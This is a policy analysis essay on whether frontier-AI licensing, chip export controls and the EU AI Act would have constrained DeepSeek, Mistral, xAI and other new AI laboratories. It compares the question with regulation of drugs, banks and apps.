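DeepSeek trained V3 in China with Chinese staff and money from a Chinese hedge fund. If it had ignored an American development license, the regulator would have had no data center to inspect and little property to seize. DeepSeek needed approval from the Chinese authorities before it offered its chatbot to the public in China, but an American refusal would not have affected that approval.

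A deployment license would have had more effect. In January 2025 DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and the government could have ordered Apple and Google to remove it. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority blocked the service, and South Korea's had new downloads suspended for about two months. Both acted over privacy, and neither action affected people who ran the model on their own computers.

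DeepSeek published R1's weights under a license that lets anyone copy, change and resell them. R1 has the same 671 billion parameters as V3, stored at roughly one byte each, so a copy fits on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. Microsoft was offering the model on its cloud nine days after the release. A regulator could have stopped Microsoft, but not the people who already had the file. In a November 2026 report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compare such models with the Huawei equipment that Congress paid to remove from rural phone networks. Workers can find a radio on a tower, but a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

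Still, a model the size of R1 needs a server with many expensive chips, and most businesses rent one. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, said its Chinese models run only through approved American providers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A license that bound these providers would have reached Airbnb. It would probably have removed R1 from most large American companies and left it with researchers, hobbyists and criminals. That is an awkward result for a rule meant to stop AI from helping terrorists make weapons, because careful companies like Airbnb were never the main worry.

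Open weights make one part of licensing easier, because the regulator can test the model without the developer's help, as the Commerce Department's testing center did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. A process standard is much harder to check abroad. American auditors would have to examine DeepSeek's procedures in Hangzhou, and either the company or the Chinese government could refuse. So a licensing office would have had to judge DeepSeek mainly by an outcome standard, the kind it was least able to write.

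### What the chip controls did to DeepSeek

The United States has tried to hold back Chinese AI developers by limiting the chips they can buy. In October 2022 it stopped sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which DeepSeek later used to train V3. Sales of the H800 stayed legal until the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023.

V3 is therefore poor evidence that a strict chip ban would have failed, because DeepSeek used the H800, a chip designed to be legal under the first version of the rules. The H800's slower connections did reduce DeepSeek's usable computing power. DeepSeek's engineers reported setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, to manage communication. An H100 cluster would have needed some of that too, so by this measure the controls reduced DeepSeek's computing power by less than 15 percent.

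Chip controls restrict very large training runs better than efficient ones. At the European Commission's figure for an H100's throughput, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, or some 23,000 chips working for a hundred days. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which fewer than 1,200 chips could supply in the same period. Customs officers have some chance of noticing 23,000 smuggled chips, but 1,200 would fit in a modest number of servers, so a government would have needed near-perfect enforcement to stop V3.

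There is good evidence that the controls slowed DeepSeek later. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it had used less training compute. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in 2026, used about a fiftieth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4 from the year before. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a successor to R1 after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Chinese officials were partly responsible for that delay, because they had encouraged DeepSeek to use those chips.

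Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template." They point out that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of restrictions, and suggest that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. The gap did narrow, but that doesn't show the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them. The scarcity explanation is plausible for DeepSeek, whose engineers worked hard to save computing time. But Liang's fund had been building its own clusters for years, and a company with more chips also has reasons to use them efficiently.

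The Entity List, which names companies that Americans may not supply without a license, has a mixed record too. Zhipu (Z.ai) is on it. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. A government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid tension with Beijing, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Creative Collaboration's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

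American policy on chips has also changed direction repeatedly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200, in order to create demand for Chinese chips.

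In November the department tightened the rules again. A loophole had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling such access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a license is now required for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. This comes close to a development license for Chinese laboratories that train abroad, but if it had existed in 2024, it would not have affected V3, which DeepSeek trained in China.

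### Mistral and the EU AI Act

Only a European license could have controlled Mistral's training. In late 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Mistral, then six months old, fought these rules. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products built on AI models, not the models themselves. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, warned that the act could kill the company.

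France took up the cause, joining Germany and Italy in a November paper that proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The negotiators nevertheless agreed in December on binding duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

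Mistral lost the main argument, but the final law exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they count as posing systemic risk, and it lets developers use a code of practice to show that they comply. Less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because Mistral's supporters had argued that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American technology companies.

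The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. If the EU had chosen a license instead, on the same timetable, Mistral would have released both Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2 more than a year before it needed permission. Once the license applied, Mistral would have had to write the safety framework it had promised in Seoul and let in outside auditors, and it could have afforded both.

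A ban on releasing capable models with open weights would have been a greater threat to Mistral's business. But France would have helped write the license, and it had opposed even binding duties, so it would hardly have accepted terms that shut down its best-known AI company. A European regulator would have had the same trouble with DeepSeek as an American one, because it could have blocked the app in Europe but not stopped the training run in China.

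### The dispute over distillation

American law might reach a foreign laboratory that distills an American company's model. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations," which hid where the requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies estimate that the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

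Release dates weaken the case against DeepSeek. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough to have been used for the original. DeepSeek denied in its *Nature* article that it had trained R1 on answers copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training text, taken from the web, probably included some AI-generated material.

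Moonshot likewise denies having used distillation to build Kimi K3. Officials said in July 2026 that the company had copied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the agencies repeated the charge in September. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to contribute much to K3's training, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-owned Global Times.

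Nobody outside the companies can say how much distillation contributed. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, but small amounts of good data can have large effects in the later stages of training. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how university researchers used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

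Distillation is legal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration treats small or authorized distillation as normal and calls it theft when a company uses fraudulent accounts on a large scale. A deployment license could have required American developers to check who their customers were. This would have made such copying more expensive but would not have ended it, since the resellers' business is to get around those checks.

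An American entrant has also borrowed from Chinese ones. 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Thinking Machines based Inkling's architecture on DeepSeek-V3 and refined the model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines says it trained Inkling from scratch, which is compatible with that report, since a company can copy a published design and still train its own parameters. No license could have withdrawn the design, because DeepSeek had described it in a paper. A ban on Chinese models, however, could have made the Kimi data unlawful to use. That would have made Thinking Machines' work slightly harder, and it might have turned to an American open model, since the terms of the leading closed ones forbid using them to train a competitor.

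### The fight over Chinese open models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and said it rivaled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Within days the Trump administration was again considering restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several restrictions that officials had rejected the year before. These included putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, using supply-chain rules against their models, and letting American companies host those models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

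On July 22, 179 startups signed a letter against a ban on Chinese models. *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (张颖, 2026) reports their claim that nearly half of the startups surveyed had built products directly on such models. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a broader defense of open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories by early August, among them Mistral, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that people defending against hacking need capable models too.

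*Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that the second letter never mentions China. Many signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and a startup that builds on Kimi avoids paying for a closed model. Their argument could still be right, but the number of signatures is better evidence of who uses open models than of how risky those models are.

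OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a blanket ban on open models but wanted measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states, along with safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security's article supports the tests but describes the distillation measures as a way to exclude Chinese competitors while leaving Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines alone. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote more bluntly that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." People made the same argument about licensing and incumbents in 2023, but the newcomers at risk are now mostly Chinese.

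The administration has so far avoided a ban. The voluntary testing framework it completed that summer does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage that use without prohibiting it. Beijing may do more to limit the supply, because it can stop DeepSeek from publishing its next model, which no American license could do. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Chinese government was weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

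### Would a license have handed the field to foreign laboratories?

Opponents of a national license argue that it would burden American companies but not their foreign rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the growth of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among many AI models. These models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Their share of the whole market is surely lower, because OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The rise also happened while American developers needed no license, and low prices and open weights were enough to win those customers.

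A license would have added to that advantage only if it did more than cost money. A fee of $10 million a year would not have made Thinking Machines uncompetitive with Moonshot, but a rule against publishing weights might have. Reflection and Thinking Machines both chose to enter the market with open models. Such a rule would have forced them to sell closed models against larger rivals while Americans kept downloading Kimi and DeepSeek for free.

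The argument that an American license would have reached foreign laboratories depends on combining several controls. Just Security's article proposes that Chinese models, like American ones, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. China already requires approval before foreign models are sold there, so it would have little ground to object. If Europe, Japan and Britain adopted the same tests, a laboratory that refused them would lose most of the world's richest customers. Chip controls already work partly through allies. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chip-manufacturing machines, restricted their exports to China in 2023, which makes it harder for Huawei to replace Nvidia.

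Mistral would have given in to this kind of pressure because it needed American chips, wanted American customers, and had investors who expected it to sell abroad. Losing American sales would have been a weak threat to DeepSeek, which had no outside shareholders for its first two years and gave its best models away. A chip shortage was a more serious threat, but it would have limited the size of DeepSeek's models without making them safer.

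## Could delay or uncertainty have stopped a company that could pay?

Mistral released its first model five months after its founding. xAI took eight months, though the engineering took less time than that. After its announcement in July 2023, xAI trained Grok-0, a prototype with 33 billion parameters, and then spent about two months improving it into Grok-1. It launched the Grok chatbot on November 4, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of xAI*. Fortune (2023) reported that in xAI's own tests, Grok did better than Inflection's model but worse than GPT-4.

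Government approval of new products can take much longer. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the average time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed to approve a new drug rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval regime for frontier AI based on US aircraft certification, gives a median of 32.5 months in 1980 and 11 months in 2022. An AI licensing office that took 12 months would have been about as fast as the FDA was in 2022.

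### Reviews of 3, 12 and 24 months

Mistral 7B and Grok-1 would probably not have needed a license, unlike Mistral Large and Grok-2. The table shows when each model would have come out if a review had begun on the day it was ready.

| Model | Actual release | 3-month review | 12-month review | 24-month review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | December 2023 | September 2024 | September 2025 |
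| Grok-1 | November 2023 | February 2024 | November 2024 | November 2025 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | November 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |

A three-month wait would have been a nuisance. After a 12-month review, Mistral would have started selling Mistral Large a month after DeepSeek released R1, a much stronger model, for free, and Grok-2 would have come out in the same month as GPT-5.

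The cost estimate assumes the worst case, in which the company has its chips and staff ready but can't use them until the license arrives. It assumes that Mistral had 2,500 chips and xAI 7,000, enough for each to train its model in about a hundred days, and that each chip cost $2 an hour. It also assumes that Mistral had 30 employees and xAI 100, each costing $300,000 a year. The last column uses an estimate, cited in *Certified Safe*, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

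| Review | Mistral: idle chips | Mistral: staff | xAI: idle chips | xAI: staff | Compute a rival would need to match the model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $11 million | $2 million | $31 million | $8 million | 77 percent |
| 12 months | $44 million | $9 million | $123 million | $30 million | 35 percent |
| 24 months | $88 million | $18 million | $245 million | $60 million | 13 percent |

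A 24-month wait would have cost Mistral $106 million, nearly its entire seed round, or about a fifth of what it had raised by early 2024. A 12-month wait would have cost xAI $153 million, more than it had reported raising from outside investors by December 2023. Both sums far exceed the $10 million a year assumed for compliance, so idle time would have been the main expense of a license for a company with a large cluster. At the same rental price, the 100,000 chips in xAI's Colossus would have cost $4.8 million a day, so two days of waiting would have cost about as much as a year of compliance.

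Few companies would have left their chips idle. Under a deployment license, a developer could have trained its next model while officials examined the last one. Under a development license, it could have run experiments, trained models below the threshold, or rented out its chips. A company renting chips from others could have delayed signing the contract, though chips were so scarce in 2023 that it might have lost its place in the queue.

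The loss of position is harder to avoid. If a model was delayed by two years, a rival could match it with an eighth of the compute (last column of the table). *Certified Safe* reports that the largest training runs were also growing more than fourfold a year. Combined, these effects would have given the leading developers' newest models the equivalent of about 11 times the delayed model's compute after one year, and 128 times after two.

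That calculation assumes the leaders didn't have to wait. The damage to an entrant depends less on the length of the review than on whether its rivals wait as long. If every developer had waited 12 months, the whole American field would have moved back a year, and xAI would have kept its place relative to OpenAI. But OpenAI could have kept selling the models it had already released, while xAI and Mistral had little or nothing to sell. DeepSeek would have gained on all of them, since an American license would not have delayed its training in China.

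A well-designed procedure would have shortened the wait. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator authorize the training run first, then agree with the developer on requirements and tests while the model trains. Only the final tests and the decision would then delay the release. A statute could also set a deadline, though the AI proposals of 2023 did not. Until 1962, a new drug was approved automatically in the United States unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days. After Congress removed that rule, the average approval time nearly quadrupled, partly because companies also had to submit much more evidence.

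### Why the funding would have changed too

The comparison above sets the cost of waiting against the money the companies actually raised. With a license requirement, investors might have offered less, or nothing, because they invest based on what they expect a company to earn, and a license affects both how much it can earn and when.

A simple rule shows how this works. Let *M* be the payoff an investor expects per dollar if no license is needed, after allowing for all the usual risks. Let *p* be the probability that the company gets its license, *t* the delay in years and *r* the annual return the investor demands. The investment is worth making if

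*p* × *M* / (1 + *r*)^*t* ≥ 1

An investor who expects $1.50 back per dollar invested and demands a 30 percent annual return needs to believe that the company has at least a 67 percent chance of getting a license, if the license comes without delay. With a 12-month delay, the required chance rises to 87 percent. With a 24-month delay, even a guaranteed license is not enough, because $1.50 two years later is worth only 89 cents to this investor today. A company with this backer would then not have bought chips or applied for a license, and nobody would have counted it among the companies that licensing stopped.

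An investor who expects a return of $5 for each dollar invested would accept a 24-month delay and a 34 percent chance of a license. Delay and uncertainty would therefore have stopped the companies that investors were only mildly interested in. The founders of xAI, SSI and Thinking Machines had reputations that lead investors to expect a $5 return.

Releasing a model also helps a company raise money. Mistral raised €385 million less than three months after it released Mistral 7B. xAI launched Grok six months before it raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion, though *Certified Safe* cites it as a company that reached that valuation before its first product launch. If Grok-1 had needed a 12-month review, xAI would have had to ask for that money with nothing on the market. A compute threshold would have spared both companies this problem by letting them prove themselves with small models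 first.

A license with clear standards could have made investors more willing to fund an entrant. Uncertainty is a bigger obstacle to innovation than regulation itself, according to Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*. The best evidence comes from medical devices. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) examined FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. After the FDA published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent. In the rule above, such guidance shortens *t* and lets an investor estimate *p*.

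Official testing can also reassure customers. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, which compares European and American rules for medical devices, estimates that the market would shut down without the information from regulatory testing, because buyers could not judge the risk. But hundreds of millions of people used chatbots that no government had approved, so a license would have increased demand for chatbots less than approval increases demand for heart implants.

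There is also evidence that uncertainty can help companies that are behind. Keum (2020) found that when economic policy is uncertain, lagging firms innovate more relative to the leaders and industries become less concentrated. The effect is strongest in concentrated, fast-changing industries that spend heavily on research, like frontier AI. But Keum found this only for innovation, not for capital investment, and training a frontier model requires a large capital investment. The result might apply to DeepSeek, which already had a cluster and needed no outside investors, but it is weak evidence about a startup that has yet to raise its first round.

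Uncertainty about regulation did not deter investors from putting large sums into Mistral and SSI. Mistral closed its December 2023 round in the same month that negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act. SSI raised its first billion dollars in September 2024, days after California's legislature passed a safety bill for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which the governor later vetoed. However, neither the Act nor the bill required a license, and investors may have guessed that the rules would end up weak.

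### Companies with money and no product

SSI would have been less vulnerable to delay than any other entrant because it had planned from the start to work for years without selling anything. If it had applied for a development license at its founding in June 2024 and waited 24 months, it would have received the license in June 2026, when it still had no model to release. In the meantime it could have run experiments below the threshold, so it would have lost time only if it had wanted a very large training run before the license arrived.

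Doubt about the decision would have been a greater problem for SSI. Its investors' return depends on a single product, a safe superintelligence, which no regulator has ever had to judge. Under an outcome standard, nobody in 2024 could have said what evidence would be enough. Some investors would have concluded that the government would never allow SSI to sell what it was building. Others might have thought a strict regulator would favor the one laboratory that had made safety its whole purpose. SSI's backers had already accepted that it might never produce anything, so this added doubt would probably have lowered its valuation without ending its funding.

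Thinking Machines was in more of a hurry, releasing Inkling 17 months after its founding. A 12-month review would have delayed the release to July 2027. While it waited, it would have had some income from Tinker, its fine-tuning service, which would probably not have needed its own license. Its $2 billion seed round would have covered the cost of the wait many times over.

A company's staff might not have waited for a license. Daniel Gross left SSI for Meta in 2025, and within a year of Thinking Machines' founding, Andrew Tulloch had left it for Meta and Barret Zoph for OpenAI. They left even without a licensing delay. Researchers who join a startup usually want to see their models in use and their shares gain value, and a long review would have postponed both. A rival with a licensed model and a large cluster could have offered them work immediately. Inflection and Adept lost their founders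 and much of their staff this way, so a 12-month review might have been more dangerous for Thinking Machines than the cost suggests.

### What happened after new rules for drugs, banks and apps

Other industries give some idea of how many newcomers a new rule deters. Drugs are the closest legal parallel, because a company needs government approval to sell one. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Companies had introduced 233 drugs with an active compound never sold before from 1957 to 1961. They introduced 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that.

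The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had caused the entire decline. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then projected it forward and attributed the gap between the projection and the actual number to the law. Reason's *Drug Regulations*, an admiring summary from the same year, reports that he also found that the law added at least two years to development and caused consumers a net loss of 5 to 10 percent of their drug spending.

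The FDA replied that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, but Peltzman had evidence against this. Experts rated fewer than 10 percent of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. Other critics argued more convincingly that researchers might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, or that thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law said. Advances in toxicology would also have made testing more expensive. Peltzman's method attributes the effects of all three to regulation.

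Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the effect of regulation from other causes by using Britain as a control. British companies had the same science and the same alarm over thalidomide, but British law did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. Their estimate is more likely too low than too high, because they treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation.

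A doubling of costs would not have stopped a rich AI laboratory. Twice the chip cost of training Inkling is still only about 1 percent of Thinking Machines' seed round. Testing an AI model also takes weeks or months, while the clinical trials that accounted for most of the added cost of drugs can take up to a decade. A year's delay could do more damage, because it could use up a model's entire commercial life. xAI has released a new major version of Grok every several months, whereas a successful drug sells for years under patent and would lose only part of that time.

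New banks also need a license, called a charter, and they became rare after the 2008 financial crisis. American regulators approved an average of 144 charter applications a year from 2000 to 2007, but only 71 in total from 2010 to 2023. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025), which reports these figures, blames the decline on a complex and burdensome licensing process.

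*Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) concludes instead that at least 75 percent of the decline in new banks would have happened without new regulation. Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, modeled bank openings in each American county and year using interest rates, population, income, unemployment, people's credit records and markers for each major change in regulation. The model predicts 136 new banks for 2006, and 34 with the weak economy of 2013 but no new regulation.

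Regulation could still have caused more than the other 25 percent of the decline. When Adams and Gramlich kept the healthy economy of 2006 in their model and added whatever else had changed by 2010, it predicted just 9 new banks. Some of that change was regulation and some was probably a new fear of risk, and there is no way to separate the two in the data. Regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none to 93 percent of the decline. The effects of the economy and regulation overlap because low interest rates and a hard application process can each deter the same founder. Later data point to a larger role for regulation than the 75 percent figure suggests, since interest rates rose above 5 percent in 2023 and new banks did not return in anywhere near their old numbers.

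A new bank is a poor model for a frontier laboratory. New banks have $33 million in assets on average and almost always serve one local market, where profits are modest and a small change in costs can determine whether a bank opens. The banking case is more useful for showing how causes can overlap. If America had adopted a license in 2024 and startups had then stopped training frontier models, many people would have blamed the license, although Inflection, Adept and Character.AI gave up training them that year without one.

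Entry can also fall steeply after a law that requires no license. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. The law applied to any developer with European users, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and other factors may have contributed.

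They found that a law can deter entry before it takes effect, because developers deciding whether to build an app consider revenue from later years. If Congress had passed a licensing law in 2024 that took effect in 2026, it would therefore have influenced SSI's investors immediately. The number of successful apps also fell almost as much as the total number of apps. Nobody could tell in advance which apps would succeed, so deterring half of the developers meant losing nearly half of the successful apps. Success in AI was also hard to predict, and few investors in 2023 would have picked DeepSeek, which began as a Chinese hedge fund's research team, as a future rival to OpenAI.

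Most apps, though, are far smaller ventures than frontier laboratories. Developers were adding about 200,000 apps a quarter, and most of those apps earned little. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. A few days of a lawyer's time can cost more than a small app will ever earn. xAI, which spent $34 million on chips to train Grok-2, would not have abandoned the model over a lawyer's bill. The 47 percent figure is therefore a better guide to how a broad license would affect hobbyists than to how it would have affected xAI.

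### Whether newcomers wait longer

If an entrant had waited 12 months while OpenAI waited three, it would have fallen nine months further behind with every model. *Certified Safe* argues that product approval tends to favor "larger, older producers", and that this can happen without corruption or lobbying. Frequent applicants get faster decisions and have to supply less evidence.

Evidence from the drug industry supports this. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) analyzed 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including drugs it never approved. The FDA's familiarity with large companies explained between 30 and 55 percent of their advantage in approval speed. It had seen many of their applications before and knew how carefully they worked. Being early to treat a disease, when patients were pressing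 for a first drug, also helped, and the two factors together explained up to 70 percent of the advantage. The researchers found no consistent evidence that political influence mattered.

Small drug companies lost research productivity as well as time. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990), which also used Britain as a control, found that FDA rules had devastated the productivity of small American companies, while the largest apparently benefited. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) studied the effects of the FDA relaxing its rules for some established types of medical device but not for others. More companies entered the relaxed categories, and innovation rose most among small firms with little experience of regulation.

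xAI and SSI were rich, but they were also inexperienced applicants. They had no record with any regulator, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been sharing models with government testers since 2023 or 2024. A founder's years at OpenAI would have helped with writing the application, but the regulator would still have had to learn how the new company worked.

The evidence on medical devices points the other way. In the published version of Stern's study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the first device of its kind took 34 percent (7.2 months) longer to get approved than the ones that followed, which implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for its followers. Stern estimated that the delay added more than 7 percent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The pioneer waited longer mainly because the FDA had not yet worked out its procedure, and how new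 the technology was made little difference. Companies short of money seem to have avoided going first, since they were 25 to 52 percent less common among pioneers than among followers.

By this reasoning, delays to incumbents could have helped entrants. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI and Google would have applied before Mistral or xAI and been delayed while the regulator learned its job. With a threshold of 10^26, the first applicant would probably have been xAI, with Grok-3. xAI could have afforded the delay, but it would have been holding 100,000 chips while it waited.

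*Certified Safe* presents the burden on entrants as easy to fix through subsidies, funded by fees on applicants, and more help from the regulator. The FDA charges similar fees, which supply $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion it spends on the safety of medical products. But subsidies would have done little for the companies in this comparison, since all of them could pay. *Certified Safe* calls the delay that approval would impose on every developer a "deep challenge", however, because no lead in AI lasts longer than a year and a faster review may be less reliable.

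Help from the regulator would have been more useful to xAI or SSI than money. Officials could meet a new company before it applies, tell it which tests they expect and get to know its staff. This would reduce the advantage that Carpenter and colleagues found for companies the regulator already knows. Published guidance would also help, if AI applicants responded to it as device makers did. Finding the officials would be difficult, however. *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5 percent of people with doctorates in AI work in government, although it expects so few applications at a time that a small staff could give each one close attention. SSI would have needed that attention most, because it had never submitted a model to anyone and was working on a kind of system for which no tests existed.

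## Would a license have kept out universities and small labs instead?

The entrants could have paid for a license, but a university group funded by research grants could not. Many opponents of licensing in 2023 were thinking of such groups, or of nonprofits and startups much poorer than Mistral. They expected OpenAI and Google to absorb the costs while smaller developers dropped out. Whether that would have happened depends mostly on which small developers the law covered, and the 2023 proposals differ widely on this.

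### The case that licensing protects incumbents

Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for limited government, published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* in the week of Altman's Senate testimony. The group argued that Altman could easily support licensing because OpenAI already had billions of dollars in funding. It said a startup with a better product would face compliance costs once it grew past "a certain arbitrary size," giving it a reason to stay small.

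Companies do behave this way. French law imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French firms have just under 50. But an AI startup that stayed just under 10^26 FLOP would have spent more than $100 million on chips for one training run, so it would not be small.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that a license would fail as a safety measure and still concentrate the industry. Malicious developers would ignore it, so the government would have to watch data centers for large training runs. The cost of reaching any given capability would also keep falling, as it did between 2012 and 2019, when training an image classifier to the same performance became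 44 times cheaper. Eventually too many people could afford to train a dangerous model for anyone to police, so the license would delay the problem by a few years at most.

During those years, a handful of companies would supply everyone else's models. A security flaw in one model would affect thousands of apps, and every employer might screen a job applicant with the same model. The licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who lacked expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and evaluate state-of-the-art models instead.

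Their two complaints, that a license can't be enforced and that it would concentrate AI development, can both be true for universities, even though they seem to conflict. A university obeys the law even when criminals don't, so a poorly enforced license could keep out the people least likely to do harm.

Their main example, Falcon, is less convincing. It was then one of the most capable open models, and they put the cost of training it on 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 60 days at less than $1 million. That estimate uses the low end of the rental prices they cite, and the high end gives about $2.3 million. More importantly, neither Biden's threshold nor a license for models like GPT-4 would have covered Falcon. Training its 40 billion parameters on a trillion tokens comes to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of the European threshold.

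Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organization fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in a July 2023 essay. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator that insisted on such a guarantee would, he thought, end up restricting who could have the full model, leaving a few companies and governments with far more power than everyone else. He wanted the law to regulate uses instead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also opposed licensing because it saw it as a barrier to new developers.

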